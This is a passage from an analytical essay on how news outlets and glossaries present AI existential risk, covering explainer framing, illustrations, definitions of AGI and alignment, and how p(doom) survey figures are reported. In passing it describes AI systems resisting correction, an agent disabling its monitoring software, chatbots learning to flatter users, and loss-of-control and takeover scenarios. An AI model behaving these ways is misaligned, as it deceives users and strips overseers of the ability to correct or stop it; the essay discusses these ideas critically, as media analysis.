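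The items on Walsh's list overlap. The paperclip story gives a reason an AI might get rid of people. The bioweapon is a means of killing them, which a paperclip machine could use. "We'll never know" is an argument about the limits of prediction. Someone who reads the list as five separate dangers will count some of them twice, and may never notice that the first three all depend on somebody building a superintelligence.

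Lists can also blur whether an AI or a person does the killing. In Walsh's bioweapon scenario, a superintelligent AI makes the virus. His evidence, however, is an experiment in which researchers at Stanford University used an AI model of genetic sequences to design 16 new viruses, then ordered the material by post from a laboratory for at most a couple of hundred thousand dollars. People made every decision in that experiment, so it is good evidence for concern about misuse but hardly any evidence about loss of control. The British headlines about Clifford had also confused these two dangers in 2023.

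Numerama suggests in its standfirst that the most credible danger is perhaps (*peut-être*) unemployment, disinformation and division. That is easy to believe if it means that these immediate harms are likely. But the headline question is whether AI could make humanity disappear, and mass unemployment would probably not do that. The scenario that readers are most likely to accept therefore has the least to do with the question in the headline.

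Walsh's text appeared in Canada under a different French headline. Tolerance.ca's *Comment l’IA pourrait-elle provoquer la disparition de l’humanité ?* (2026) asks how AI could make humanity disappear and offers "five possible scenarios", while Numerama asks whether it *really* could and puts the five "under scrutiny". Numerama's wording suits the text better, because Walsh spends as much effort rebutting the scenarios as describing them, and a reader who saw only the Canadian headline would expect five warnings.

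Clubic's explainer includes a scenario that lists tend to omit because it isn't dramatic. Rochefort writes in a summary for social media that the loss of control may look more like gradual dependence than an uprising, with people handing over one decision after another until they can no longer take them back. This is much closer to some versions of the argument for existential risk than a robot army is, and it avoids the comparison with a bomb, which Nerlich complains is wrong. It would also be hard to give a number in a countdown, because it does not happen on a particular day.

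### What questions leave out

Explainers built around questions can cover politics and the quality of the evidence, which do not fit easily into a list of disasters. Deutschlandfunk, for example, asks which dangers AI poses and how realistic regulation is, and it tells readers early on that the calls for a pause followed several disturbing incidents in which AI software acted on its own.

A question lets an editor raise a claim without being responsible for it, which is a weakness. "Is the end of humanity looming?" doesn't commit Deutschlandfunk to an answer. The first *Stuttgarter Zeitung* explainer is more careful, because "if so" leaves open the possibility that AI cannot wipe out humanity. Its standfirst accurately summarises the third step in the usual argument, that people might stand in the way of an AI's goals, and then breaks off with "And then?", which gives readers a strong reason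 to read on.

Six days later the same newspaper asked readers to choose whether AI will wipe out humanity or whether doomsday scenarios distract from the real dangers. Both could be true, and calling the other dangers "real" assumes from the start that extinction is not a real danger.

The article had appeared earlier that day on the web portal freenet as *Welche konkreten Gefahren drohen durch KI?* (2026) ("What concrete dangers does AI pose?"). Freenet's headline mentions neither the end of the world nor scaremongering. In its standfirst, some thinkers warn of a "loss of control", where the *Stuttgarter Zeitung* has "total loss of control". Freenet tagged the text with Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer who has often dismissed such fears, and with "thought experiment", "copyright infringement" and "nonsense", so the article evidently covers both sides and some immediate harms. The Black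 Forest newspaper Schwarzwälder Bote then used the *Stuttgarter Zeitung*'s livelier presentation for *Weltuntergang durch KI* (2026). A reader who saw all three might take them for separate assessments.

In *KI-Debatte* (2026), published on 15 September, the broadcaster Euronews explained the dispute by asking who the "doomers" and the "boosters" were. Asking this presupposes two camps, which are easy to remember. The labels describe some of the loudest participants, but they don't fit the academics whom the Science Media Center had consulted the day before. Someone who wants regulation, considers the risks real and admits that nobody can measure them well is neither a doomer nor a booster. Coverage that sorts people into camps will tend to leave such experts out or assign them to a side.

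### "Even the developers" and "of all people"

Most of the explainers rely on the fact that the warnings came from people who build AI. Huber writes that *even* the developers warn, and Deutschlandfunk writes that *even* leading figures of the American technology industry want a pause. By using "even", both present the warnings as admissions against interest, which readers may reasonably take more seriously than warnings from people who already opposed AI.

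Stoppel (2026), published on 1 October, is headlined *Warum warnen ausgerechnet KI-Konzerne vor der Apokalypse?* ("Why are AI companies, of all people, warning of the apocalypse?"). A line above the headline calls this "doom trolling", and according to the standfirst, critics suspect a calculation that has little to do with genuine concern. The source of the warning made it believable in Huber's summary, but here it is a reason for suspicion.

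The warnings may be sincere or they may be advertising, and which reading is right depends on whether the speaker loses anything by giving the warning. A chief executive who calls a product dangerously powerful is also calling it powerful, which may please investors. A call for the whole industry to slow down could hurt a company that is behind more than one that is ahead. These are reasons to doubt Amodei and Altman, but they don't prove insincerity, since a person can believe something that is also useful. Coxon, however, gave up his job, which is hard to explain as company advertising. Coverage that treats all three men as "AI companies" loses this distinction. García-Orosa and colleagues found the same suspicion that companies use doom as advertising in the Spanish press of 2023.

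Stoppel treats the suspicion fairly, attributing it to critics and following it with open questions about what lies behind the warnings and how likely a catastrophe is. Two days earlier, Stoppel (2026), *KI außer Kontrolle*, had presented an expert group's catalogue of AI risks, from deepfakes to a superintelligence that the standfirst calls "hypothetical", and had added that the size of the danger often remains unclear. Over two weeks, n-tv's audience could read how AI might wipe out humanity, what else might go wrong and why companies talk about it. But few people read a news site that closely, so some may have seen only the paperclip scenario in the article of 16 September, or only the suspicion, reported on 1 October, that the companies' warnings are calculated.

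### Pictures

These stories are hard to illustrate because human extinction has not happened, superintelligence does not exist, and a data centre looks like a warehouse. Many picture editors choose a robot. Numerama did, and so did Information Age, which illustrated Walsh's text with two robots at the top and a robot hand with a man in a suit further down. According to the caption under the hand, superintelligence makes many people think of powerful robots, but it "could be so much more". A robot picture is an odd match for that caption, and Walsh's first three scenarios don't require robots.

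Deutschlandfunk used a collage of an enormous mechanical figure towering over a crowd and a city. According to the caption, researchers warn that AI could soon become independent and turn against people. Both the picture and the caption suggest hostility, whereas the whole point of the paperclip machine example is that the machine isn't hostile to anyone. Clubic had the same problem on a smaller scale. Its message about gradual dependence expressly rejects the idea of an uprising but ends with a robot emoji.

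Outlets usually choose the pictures, not writers, so the same text can appear beside very different images. In 2023 the French news agency AFP published an explainer from Paris with a section called "Paperclips of doom". Inquirer Technology in the Philippines ran it as *Will AI really destroy humanity?* (2023), with a picture of an AI logo and four fake Twitter accounts with computer-generated faces, which suggests fraud, an immediate harm. Prothom Alo in Bangladesh used the same title but showed a robot with a human face, photographed at a London exhibition in 2019, which suggests a new species. None of the large studies of AI news coded images, and the AI anxiety index used only headlines, so it is unknown how often European papers choose robot pictures.

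AFP was still publishing explainers on existential risk from AI in September 2026. In Canada, Noovo Info's *Technologies apocalyptiques* (2026) credits the agency with an explainer on whether AI could kill us all. The photograph beside the headline shows the head of a company called AI for Education speaking to schoolteachers at a symposium in South Carolina.

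## Newspaper glossaries of AI terms: Il Post and others

An explainer uses technical terms within a story, while a glossary defines each one separately, so a reader puzzled by one word in a news report can look up just that word. Many readers will therefore see only one entry, and if it is slanted, the rest of the glossary won't correct it for them.

Il Post's *Vocabolario minimo dell'intelligenza artificiale* ("A minimal vocabulary of artificial intelligence") is a good example of the format. The Italian online newspaper published it on 14 January 2026, eight months before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, so its editors were not reacting to that autumn's warnings.

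### The Italian vocabulary

Il Post tells readers that the debate about AI is part *fuffa* (waffle) and part jargon that shuts out anyone who doesn't know it. It advises them to ignore the waffle and offers to teach them the jargon. The line under the headline lists five terms, none of them safety terms: AGI, agent, GPU (the type of chip that runs most AI), LLM (large language model, the type of system behind chatbots) and slop (mass-produced, low-quality AI content).

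The list is roughly alphabetical and goes straight from *agente* to *allucinazione*, so it has no entry for alignment where a reader would look for one, under either the English word or the Italian *allineamento*. It also has no entry for AI safety after *AI generativa*, where one would belong.

Il Post's glossary mentions catastrophe only as something people talk about. In the AGI entry, Il Post writes that researchers and entrepreneurs invoke AGI sometimes to point the way to a new utopia and sometimes to warn of the end of the world, but it doesn't explain why a very capable system might be dangerous.

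The same entry calls AGI the "most cited and abused" abbreviation in the field before defining it, and ends by describing it as a marketing buzzword. In between, it fairly reports that nobody agrees on a definition, and that some people expect AGI within a few years, some find the goal too vague and distant, and others think it has already arrived. Calling AGI a buzzword is defensible, but that describes how the term is used rather than what it means, and a term used for marketing can also name something companies are seriously trying to build.

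Il Post defines an agent as an AI system that can act online autonomously for a user. In its example, the user gives a destination, dates and a maximum budget for a holiday, and the agent compares flights and hotels and may book them. The example is clear, but it doesn't prompt readers to ask what happens when the system does something the user did not want. One more sentence would have been enough, for example about an agent that keeps within the budget by booking a non-refundable flight with a nine-hour stopover. This small failure of alignment would have prepared readers for the argument about larger ones.

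Il Post adds that agents are still limited and unreliable. Such judgements become outdated quickly, and by July the United Nations panel was reporting that AI systems could handle increasingly long software tasks. Glossaries therefore need to date their assessments of what agents can do, although a definition of "agent" may stay accurate for years.

### Choosing the words

A glossary's editor frames the subject by choosing which words to explain. *Das große KI-Glossar* (2026), a German list of 25 terms that the portal FinanzNachrichten.de carried in September, starts from generative AI, the technology behind chatbots and image generators. Its introduction says that the ideas behind the complicated terms are often simple. That is true of a token, the small piece of text that a language model processes as a unit, but less true of alignment, because researchers disagree about what the word covers.

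In France, Begeek's *Le jargon IA part en vrille, voici les mots à vraiment connaître* (2026) covers AGI, agents, tokens, hallucinations and MCP, a standard for connecting AI systems to other software. The site says that behind each term is something at stake for products, so it presents AI mainly as a market. Euronews' *Von Ghost Launch bis Broligarchie* (2026), which appeared a week before Coxon resigned, has a more political headline. "Broligarchy" is a mocking word for the power of male technology billionaires.

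Some compilers distrust the terms they define. Bel's *Un vocabulario básico de los modelos grandes de lenguaje*, a Spanish list of 25 terms in a terminology journal, refers to systems that "go by the name of" large language models and offers a "realistic explanation" of how they work. Schindler's *Glossar* (2025), a German list for people who work in education, warns that those who use the new words wrongly lose their say. Il Post shares this worry about exclusion but treats learning the words as the solution. Schindler also wants to unsettle readers and start an argument about the words.

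American glossaries from the weeks after the resignation include more terms about existential risk. *AGI, ASI, RSI?* (2026), from the news site Zeteo, lists nine terms it says readers need "to understand the 'AI Apocalypse'", including alignment, ASI (artificial superintelligence) and RSI (recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system repeatedly improves itself). It mentions the suspicion that companies use doom as marketing, but says AI "poses enormous risks" whichever side readers take. VandeHei's *AI 101* (2026), a guide on the news site Axios, lists "misalignment" and "The Singularity" as "just plain weird" AI language, along with tokens and agents.

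A glossary with a neutral headline can still frame AI strongly. CBS News published *As AI dominates conversations, here are key terms to know* on 19 October. Its opening line links the glossary's most basic term, "artificial intelligence", to an article about gradual disempowerment, a doom scenario that resembles the slow dependence Clubic described in September. The scenario is one of the most disputed claims about AI. The accompanying video is about extinction and the need for oversight.

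Two American glossaries included safety terms before the resignation, which suggests that it did not introduce them to the genre. AI Impacts, a research project, compiled its *Glossary of AI Risk Terminology and common AI terms* around 2015. It has about 70 entries, more than 30 of which cite Nick Bostrom, and covers superintelligence, existential risk and "mind crime", the mistreatment of computations that matter morally. It has no entry for bias, privacy or job loss, so someone who relied on it alone would learn little about the harm that less intelligent AI could cause.

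TIME's 2023 glossary, *The A to Z of Artificial Intelligence*, covers both present harms and possible future dangers. It has entries for alignment and the intelligence explosion as well as bias, lobbying, automation and data labelling. The data labelling entry describes Kenyan workers who had to read violent and sexual text to help train ChatGPT. Under "explainability", TIME writes that nobody can say exactly why a given AI system behaves as it does, and that this underlies both present discrimination and possible future deception.

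### Four terms side by side

The table summarises how three of the glossaries treat four terms. Where a glossary covers the idea under another heading, the table gives that heading.

| Term | Il Post | TIME | AI Impacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | AI that can learn any intellectual task a person can learn; a buzzword | Hypothetical technology that does most economically productive tasks better than a person | Skill at intellectual tasks across at least the human range |
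| Superintelligence | A cross-reference from the word "buzzword" in the AGI entry | Under "intelligence explosion": an AI improves itself and rapidly gains power | An intellect that greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains of interest |
| Alignment | No entry between "agent" and "hallucination" | A long-term safety challenge: "aligning" AI to human values | No entry; "value loading problem": causing the AI to pursue human values |
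| Hallucination | Invented facts that a chatbot presents with conviction | A flaw: the tendency to produce false information | No entry |

The specialist list leaves out "hallucination" because the list predates chatbots that ordinary people used. It also leaves out "alignment", now the dominant term in the specialist debate, although several entries are about that problem. Vocabulary in this field changes quickly, so a glossary that lacks a term may still cover the idea.

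TIME also uses cross-references, which lead readers to different criticisms of AI companies. Its AGI entry refers readers to "hype", which covers the argument that companies stoke fears of an apocalypse and so distract regulators from present harms. Its alignment entry refers them to "competitive pressure", which explains that companies may neglect safety research in their race for more powerful systems. A reader who looks up only one of these terms sees one side of the dispute over whether the danger is exaggerated or companies take it too lightly.

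### AGI: category and authority

Definitions of AGI differ on what kind of thing it is. AI Impacts calls it a skill, while TIME calls it a future technology. The Cambridge Dictionary, which posted an entry among its new words in November 2023, lists AGI as an uncountable noun, like "electricity", although many people in the field speak of "an AGI". The choice matters because a skill comes in degrees, whereas a technology can arrive on a particular day and a company can announce it.

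OpenAI came close to such an announcement on 3 September 2026. In *AGI*, a post on a German-language blog, Januschewsky (2026) reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing for the model GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". But Zeteo wrote on 22 September that AGI "remains a hypothetical term", and that Sam Altman expected OpenAI to reach it by the end of the year. The status of AGI was therefore unclear that month even within OpenAI.

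Whether a system counts as AGI depends partly on which glossary's definition is used. A system that does most paid work better than people but cannot learn a new skill after training would qualify under TIME's definition, which is about economically productive tasks, but not under Il Post's, which is about learning. It would probably also fail Januschewsky's, which requires a system to do practically every mental task at least as well as a person. If a newspaper ran the headline "AGI achieved" over a story about such a system, the headline's accuracy would depend on a definition that few of its readers had seen.

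Much of the wording comes from companies. Begeek calls AGI the vaguest term of all, then explains it with OpenAI's Sam Altman's description of it as the equivalent of an average person one could hire as a colleague. The same remark appears in *З'явився глосарій штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a glossary from the American site TechCrunch. That glossary adds the definition from OpenAI's charter and one from Google DeepMind. All three definitions come from two companies that are trying to build AGI, so they represent a narrower range of opinion than readers might assume.

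TIME's definition is also very close to the one in OpenAI's charter, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but it leaves out autonomy and does not mention the charter. For existential risk, autonomy is the important part of the original, since a system that waits for instructions is much easier to stop than one that acts alone. Defining the term by paid work also makes readers think of jobs, which are a reasonable concern but a separate one from existential risk.

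Zeteo contrasts Altman's forecast with the views of Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who has called AGI a "marketing term" but also says that AI systems better than people at most things are close. The two rival chief executives disagree more about the word than about what is coming. An independent researcher would have added more to the entry than either of them.

Layout can also separate a definition from the dispute about it. Januschewsky argues at length that nobody can define AGI, joking that ten researchers would give eleven answers, but a box at the top of the post defines it in one sentence without qualification. Many glossaries consist entirely of such boxes, though they could briefly note that definitions differ.

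### Superintelligence and self-improvement

AI Impacts takes its definition of superintelligence from Bostrom and distinguishes systems that think like people but faster, systems made of many smaller minds, and systems that are qualitatively smarter. It mentions no doubts about whether superintelligence is possible. Communicate Online's *From superintelligence to slop*, a summary of a 2025 lexicon by the magazine MIT Technology Review, does mention such doubts. It describes superintelligence as loosely defined, heavily hyped and pursued by Big Tech, without first explaining what the term means.

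Both approaches are partly justified, because Bostrom's definition is clear enough to argue about and readers deserve to know that companies use the word to attract money. An entry could define the term by what the system would be able to do, then add in a separate sentence that no such system exists and that experts disagree about whether one will. Neither text defines superintelligence as dangerous, which is right, because the danger is a conclusion that has to be argued for.

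TIME is less careful with self-improvement. It gives "recursive self improvement" as another name for the intelligence explosion, a scenario in which an AI gains control over its own training and, in most versions, people lose control of it. AI Impacts distinguishes the process of self-improvement from the explosion, a sudden jump to superhuman ability that the process might cause. The distinction mattered little in 2023, but it matters more now that developers reportedly use AI to write most of their new code. Someone who relies on TIME's entry could mistake a report that AI is helping to build its successor for news that people have begun to lose control of AI.

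The specialist list from AI Impacts follows Bostrom in defining existential risk as the risk of an outcome that would annihilate "Earth-originating intelligent life" or drastically curtail its potential. A machine civilisation that replaced humanity would also be intelligent life from Earth, so under this definition human extinction caused by AI would be an existential catastrophe only if what followed was much poorer than what might have been. Few newspaper readers would guess this, and an editor who copied the entry would be defining a different risk from the one in the headlines.

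### Hallucination

The AI sense of "hallucinate" became so common that the Cambridge Dictionary made the verb its Word of the Year for 2023. Popular glossaries rarely seem to leave the term out, probably because anyone who has used a chatbot has run into the problem.

TIME illustrates hallucination with chatbots that have cited articles that do not exist and given nonsensical medical advice, and explains that developers train them to repeat patterns in text rather than to check facts. Il Post bases its explanation on the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who said that ChatGPT makes up things that sound right, and on critics who called such systems "stochastic parrots" in 2021. In their view, chatbots produce plausible sentences without knowing what they are saying. By citing them, Il Post shifts the entry from errors to whether machines understand anything. It attributes the view instead of asserting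 it, but gives no rival view.

*Glosslighting bei KI* (2026), a German article from November, argues that the industry should say "errors" instead of "hallucination", which it says plays the problem down. It cites a study of terms that the industry has established. Alliance Lab's *AI and languages* (2026) recommends a related article by the linguist Emily Bender and the researcher Nanna Inie that gives advice on avoiding human terms for AI.

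"Error" is a plainer word than "hallucination". It isn't obvious that "hallucination" reassures anyone, because hallucinating is a symptom of illness in people, and according to Il Post the word also draws attention to how absurd the mistakes are. The stronger objection is that hallucinating means perceiving something that isn't there, and a chatbot that invents a court case hasn't perceived anything. A glossary entry can keep the word, since readers will meet it elsewhere, and say in its first sentence that it means a false statement.

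The glossaries present hallucination as a fault of today's products, while those that include alignment present it as a problem for the distant future. Neither TIME nor Il Post mentions that the two can overlap. When developers reward a chatbot for answers that people like, it may learn to sound certain when it is wrong, which would also be a failure of alignment.

### What examples do

Two European glossary entries for generative AI are both accurate, but their examples give readers different impressions. Il Post introduces readers to a product, describing models that produce text, images, audio or video from a user's instructions and naming ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. *AI Lexicon* (2024), from the German international broadcaster DW, describes much the same technology but focuses on what goes into it, including photos people post on social media, political speeches and "(unverified) opinions".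 These details give readers grounds to worry about privacy and reliability.

Examples also influence how people understand agents. Сизов calls an AI agent a tool that carries out several tasks for the user, such as recording expenses, reserving a restaurant table or writing code. AI Impacts uses "tool AI" to mean the opposite of an agent, a system distinguished mainly by not pursuing goals. TechCrunch thus defines agents with the word specialists use for systems that are not agents. The everyday meaning of "tool" is harmless when the task is a restaurant booking, but it is less helpful when a newspaper reports that an agent disabled its monitoring software, because people do not expect a tool to have a goal that monitoring could obstruct.

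### Safety and alignment in translation

The meaning of "safety" in AI keeps changing, even in English. In the blog post *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, a founding research director of the British government's AI institute recounts that people worried about extinction adopted "AI safety" around 2015, partly to gain respectability by including tasks such as preventing self-driving cars from crashing. Some of them later began to say "AI existential safety" because the broad term had diluted their meaning. For a while, "alignment" was the narrower word for preventing catastrophe, but a researcher recently told the director, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff." The director adds that the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier.

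This is one participant's recollection, and others may remember the motives differently, but it shows why an editor cannot safely copy a definition from an older glossary.

Translation adds another difficulty. English distinguishes safety (protection against accidents and malfunctions) from security (protection against attackers), but German *Sicherheit*, Spanish *seguridad* and Italian *sicurezza* cover both. A headline about *KI-Sicherheit* might therefore concern a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, criminals who steal a model, or the risk of human extinction.

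The British institute, for example, began as the AI Safety Institute, and the government renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The change signalled a shift of emphasis towards crime and national security, and *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* connects such rebranding with political attacks on the word "safety". A translator will normally produce the same name for both in German, Spanish or Italian, so readers won't see that the name changed.

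French has two words, *sûreté* and *sécurité*, but both can mean safety, as in *sûreté nucléaire* (nuclear safety) and *sécurité routière* (road safety). Spanish and Italian have specific terms for computer security, *ciberseguridad* and *sicurezza informatica*. For AI safety, it is usually clearest to name the danger. "Preventing AI systems from causing serious harm" is longer than *sicurezza dell'IA*, but readers won't mistake it for computer security.

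Editors often leave "alignment" in English, especially in German, where *Ausrichtung* can also mean the hosting of an event. The English word at least shows readers that it is a technical term. Italian *allineamento* and French *alignement* look familiar, but they suggest margins, wheels or the non-aligned countries. The English word is no clearer, and it made Nerlich think of car tyres. Including a short explanation therefore matters more than which language the term is in.

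Translation can also change the meaning of AGI. Il Post gives *intelligenza artificiale forte* (strong artificial intelligence) as an Italian equivalent. In philosophy, since John Searle, "strong AI" has meant the claim that a suitably programmed computer would really have a mind. AGI concerns what a system can do, and the argument for existential risk does not require the system to be conscious.

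The Ukrainian text is more plainly flawed, because its careless translation can leave readers more confused than the jargon did. Сизов introduces "general artificial intelligence, or AI", using the ordinary Ukrainian abbreviation for AI in general. As a result, Altman appears to describe all AI as the equivalent of an average employee, and DeepMind appears to define AI as AI that is at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks. The heading abbreviates AGI with three letters that do not match the Ukrainian term. The text also offers "English definitions", presumably a mistranslation of "plain-English definitions".

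### Rewriting an alignment entry

TIME's alignment entry, about 120 words in seven sentences, is informative but weak as a definition. It begins by calling the alignment problem "one of the most profound long-term safety challenges in AI" and explains that future systems may be able to overpower their designers and might harm humanity. It doesn't say until the fifth sentence that researchers are working on "aligning" AI to human values, which defines the word by repeating it. The last sentence cites critics who think companies neglect this work.

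A European newspaper could print this instead, at about the same length:

> **Alignment** (Italian: *allineamento*): making an AI system pursue the goals that its developers or users intend. A company might train a chatbot on customers' ratings so that it learns to help them, but if flattery earns better ratings than correct answers, the chatbot may learn to flatter. Developers can often fix such faults. Some researchers fear that a far more capable system with the wrong goal would resist correction and, in the worst case, cause human extinction. Others expect developers to notice in time, or doubt that AI will become so capable. The definition leaves open whose goals should count, since a system that helps a criminal is aligned with its user. Protecting AI systems from hackers is a separate task (see Security).

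The definition now comes first because many people read only the first sentence of an entry. In the original, those readers would learn that alignment is important and difficult, but not what it is.

The definition uses "the goals that its developers or users intend" instead of "human values" because people disagree about values, and because a system could do exactly what its owner wants while harming everyone else. AI Impacts had already put these problems in separate entries, one about making AI pursue human values and another about developers who want their AI to fulfil their wishes. The sentence about the criminal keeps readers from assuming that an aligned system must be good.

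The example of the flattering chatbot is new, since TIME gives none. TIME's word "long-term" also suggests that alignment does not concern people who use AI today. Flattery is an undramatic case that readers may recognise, and it shows that a system can acquire the wrong goal without malice or consciousness.

The new entry still mentions extinction, because that is why the word reaches the front page. But it attributes the fear to some researchers and adds that the system would resist correction, a step TIME leaves out. Without that step, readers cannot see why a fault that is a nuisance in a chatbot might be fatal in a more powerful system.

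The critics in TIME's entry complain that companies do too little about alignment, so everyone it mentions accepts that the danger is real. The rewrite includes people who doubt the danger, and briefly gives their reasons so that they don't seem merely complacent.

TIME stated in 2023 that today's AI cannot overpower its designers. Readers who find the page years later cannot tell when "today" was. An editor who describes current technology should add the month and year.

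The Italian term and the closing reference to security are for readers whose language has one word for both safety and security. A German editor would replace the Italian term but keep the reference to security, because German also uses one word for both.

The rewrite also loses TIME's point about business incentives, which explains why a company might release a system before solving a problem it knows about. There was no room for it at this length, but a cross-reference to an entry on competition between AI companies would restore it, if the glossary has one.

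## Reporting the probability of human extinction

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is a person's estimate of how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) that the term was specialist slang until September 2026, when millions of people discovered that AI researchers routinely calculate such odds. Geoffrey Hinton has estimated the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, and Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites two more extreme estimates, 99% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and effectively zero from Yann LeCun.

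### A degree of belief

Anyone can check a weather forecaster's 20% chances of rain by seeing whether it rained on about one in five such days, but nobody can check a p(doom) this way because humanity has never gone extinct. A p(doom) expresses how strongly someone believes something, and AISafety.info's *What is "p(doom)"?* compares it to a guess about a match between two teams that have never met. Someone who gives one team a 20% chance might accept a bet on it at four to one. Nobody could collect on a bet on human extinction, so people have little incentive to estimate it carefully. They may also give a different number next week without having learned anything new.

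The main argument for stating a number anyway is that words hide disagreement. When asked for her p(doom), Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she was an optimist. The interviewer asked whether that meant zero, and she replied, "No, no, more like 15%," a figure few readers would have guessed from "optimist".

AISafety.info also reports three criticisms of p(doom). The physicist Michael Nielsen complains that people in the AI industry treat the probability as fixed, as if their own decisions could not change it. The writer Isaac King objects that a high p(doom) partly signals membership in a social group. King also points out that people define the term differently. Some include dystopias that people survive, some count only disasters before a date such as 2040, and some leave out misuse.

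Differing definitions are the most serious problem for newspapers, because they make figures printed side by side impossible to compare. Axios lists Dario Amodei's 25% after the estimates from Hinton and Musk, but Amodei was giving the chance that things go "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. *AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, considers a period of a few thousand years and counts near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy as doom. It notes that a stricter definition gives a lower probability.

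Their paper also shows how to break the estimate into four parts. Humanity survives if scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, if people ban it, if powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying us, or if people can detect and disable the dangerous ones. For each safeguard in turn, the reader supposes that the earlier ones have failed and estimates the chance that this one fails too. Multiplying the four numbers gives p(doom).

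To use invented numbers, if each safeguard has a 50% chance of failing, the total is about 6%, compared with 24% if each has a 70% chance and under 1% if each has a 30% chance. Small differences in judgement therefore produce very different totals, which may explain some of the spread among experts. Journalists can still use the method to ask an expert which safeguard is likely to fail, which would be more informative for readers than the total.

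### The researcher surveys

Many of the percentages that newspapers attribute to "AI experts" come from surveys by AI Impacts, the research project that also compiled the specialist glossary. In 2022 it received answers from 738 researchers who had published at two large machine learning conferences, a response rate of 17%. In late 2023 it surveyed authors from six leading venues, and about 15% of them (2,778) answered.

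The central question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". AI Impacts put different versions to different groups. These are the 2023 results:

| Version of the question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| No cause or period specified | 5% | 16.2% |
| Because people cannot control AI systems | 10% | 19.4% |
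| Within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

The second version of the question describes only one of the ways in which the first could come true, so its probability cannot be higher. Yet its median estimate was twice as high, and the 2022 survey had found the same. Each version went to different people, so no individual contradicted themselves, but random differences between the groups are unlikely to explain a gap that appeared in both surveys. A more plausible explanation is that loss of control gives people a specific sequence of events to picture.

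Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents to the 2023 survey gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. About 85% of the researchers contacted did not reply, and nobody knows whether they are more or less worried than those who did. The respondents are experts in machine learning, which does not make them good forecasters of how societies will use it.

Two British weeklies reported these results differently. In January 2024 *New Scientist* ran the headline "There's a 5% chance of AI causing humans to go extinct, say scientists". This presented the median of a wide range of guesses as a fact on which scientists agreed, and it left out the words about disempowerment. *The Economist* was more careful in April 2023. It reported that 48% of researchers in the 2022 survey saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as extinction, but also that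 a quarter of respondents put the chance at zero and that the median was 5%.

In the United States, a *New York Times* essay in March 2023 gave only one of these figures. Yuval Noah Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin wrote that half of more than 700 researchers saw a 10% or greater chance of extinction or similar disempowerment. They asked whether readers would board a plane if half its engineers gave it a 10% chance of crashing. But the question about losing control had gone to only some of the 738 researchers, and 162 answered it, so "half" meant about 80 people.

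Axios used the same comparison in 2026, with a safety chief at Boeing as the speaker. The comparison fairly shows why a risk that sounds modest inside a laboratory alarms everyone else. It also makes the number seem better supported than it is, because aircraft engineers have test results and crash records. Axios explains that inside a lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, but that is hardly reassuring, since few people would board a plane whose engineers had no idea how safe it was.

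### Ten answers, three headlines

An invented survey illustrates the choice of figures. Ten researchers estimate the probability of human extinction from AI at 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 10, 20 and 90%.

The median is the middle of the list. With ten answers it lies halfway between the fifth and the sixth, which are both 5%. The mean is the sum of the answers, 143, divided by ten, or 14.3%. Four of the ten researchers (40%) said at least 10%. An editor could truthfully print any of these:

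- "Typical AI expert puts risk of human extinction at 5%"
- "AI experts put risk of human extinction at 14% on average"
- "Four in ten AI experts see at least a 10% risk of human extinction"

The second headline is accurate, but nobody in the survey gave an answer close to 14%. Most of that figure comes from the one researcher who answered 90%. Without that answer, the mean would be 5.9%, while the median would still be 5%. The real surveys are skewed in the same way, which is why their means are so far above most of their medians.

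The third headline depends on which threshold the editor chooses. "Six in ten AI experts see less than a 10% risk" describes the same answers but sounds much calmer. People like round numbers, and two of the ten researchers answered exactly 10%, so changing "at least 10%" to "more than 10%" lowers the share from 40% to 20%. Field confuses the two when summarising the AI Impacts survey, writing that roughly 40% gave more than a 10% chance, although the published range of 38% to 51% is for at least 10%.

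Readers would not learn from any of the three headlines that two researchers answered zero and one answered 90%. If there is room for only one figure, the median is the safest, because a single extreme answer cannot change it much. But the disagreement is arguably the main finding, and journalists could report it in a sentence such as "answers ranged from 0 to 90%, and six in ten were 5% or lower".

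### What the experts know

Asking people only for a probability of human extinction cannot show whether they know the arguments behind it. To test respondents' knowledge of those arguments, Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and received 111 responses. About two thirds came from academics and 9% from AI safety researchers.

The survey included the term "instrumental convergence", the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goal. This tendency explains why the machine in Nick Bostrom's paperclip story resists its makers, and the usual argument for existential risk makes little sense without it.

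According to the paper's abstract, only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence. But in the detailed results, 21% is the share who knew the term well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had *only* heard of it. The remaining 16% or so must have known a little about it, so at least 37% had heard of it, and probably more. A reporter who relied on the abstract would make the experts look more ignorant than they were, although the correct figures are still striking.

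Field also found that experts who knew the safety literature were more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement.

The evidence doesn't show that learning about AI's dangers makes people worry more. People who already fear AI have more reason to read about its dangers, so the worry may have come first. The relationship is also weak in places. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the view that catastrophic risks are overstated was 0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. Participants' opinions barely changed after they read one of four short passages,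 three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article, though a five-minute text is a weak test. And 51% of the experts agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in advanced AI, so some of them evidently accepted the idea of instrumental convergence without knowing the term.

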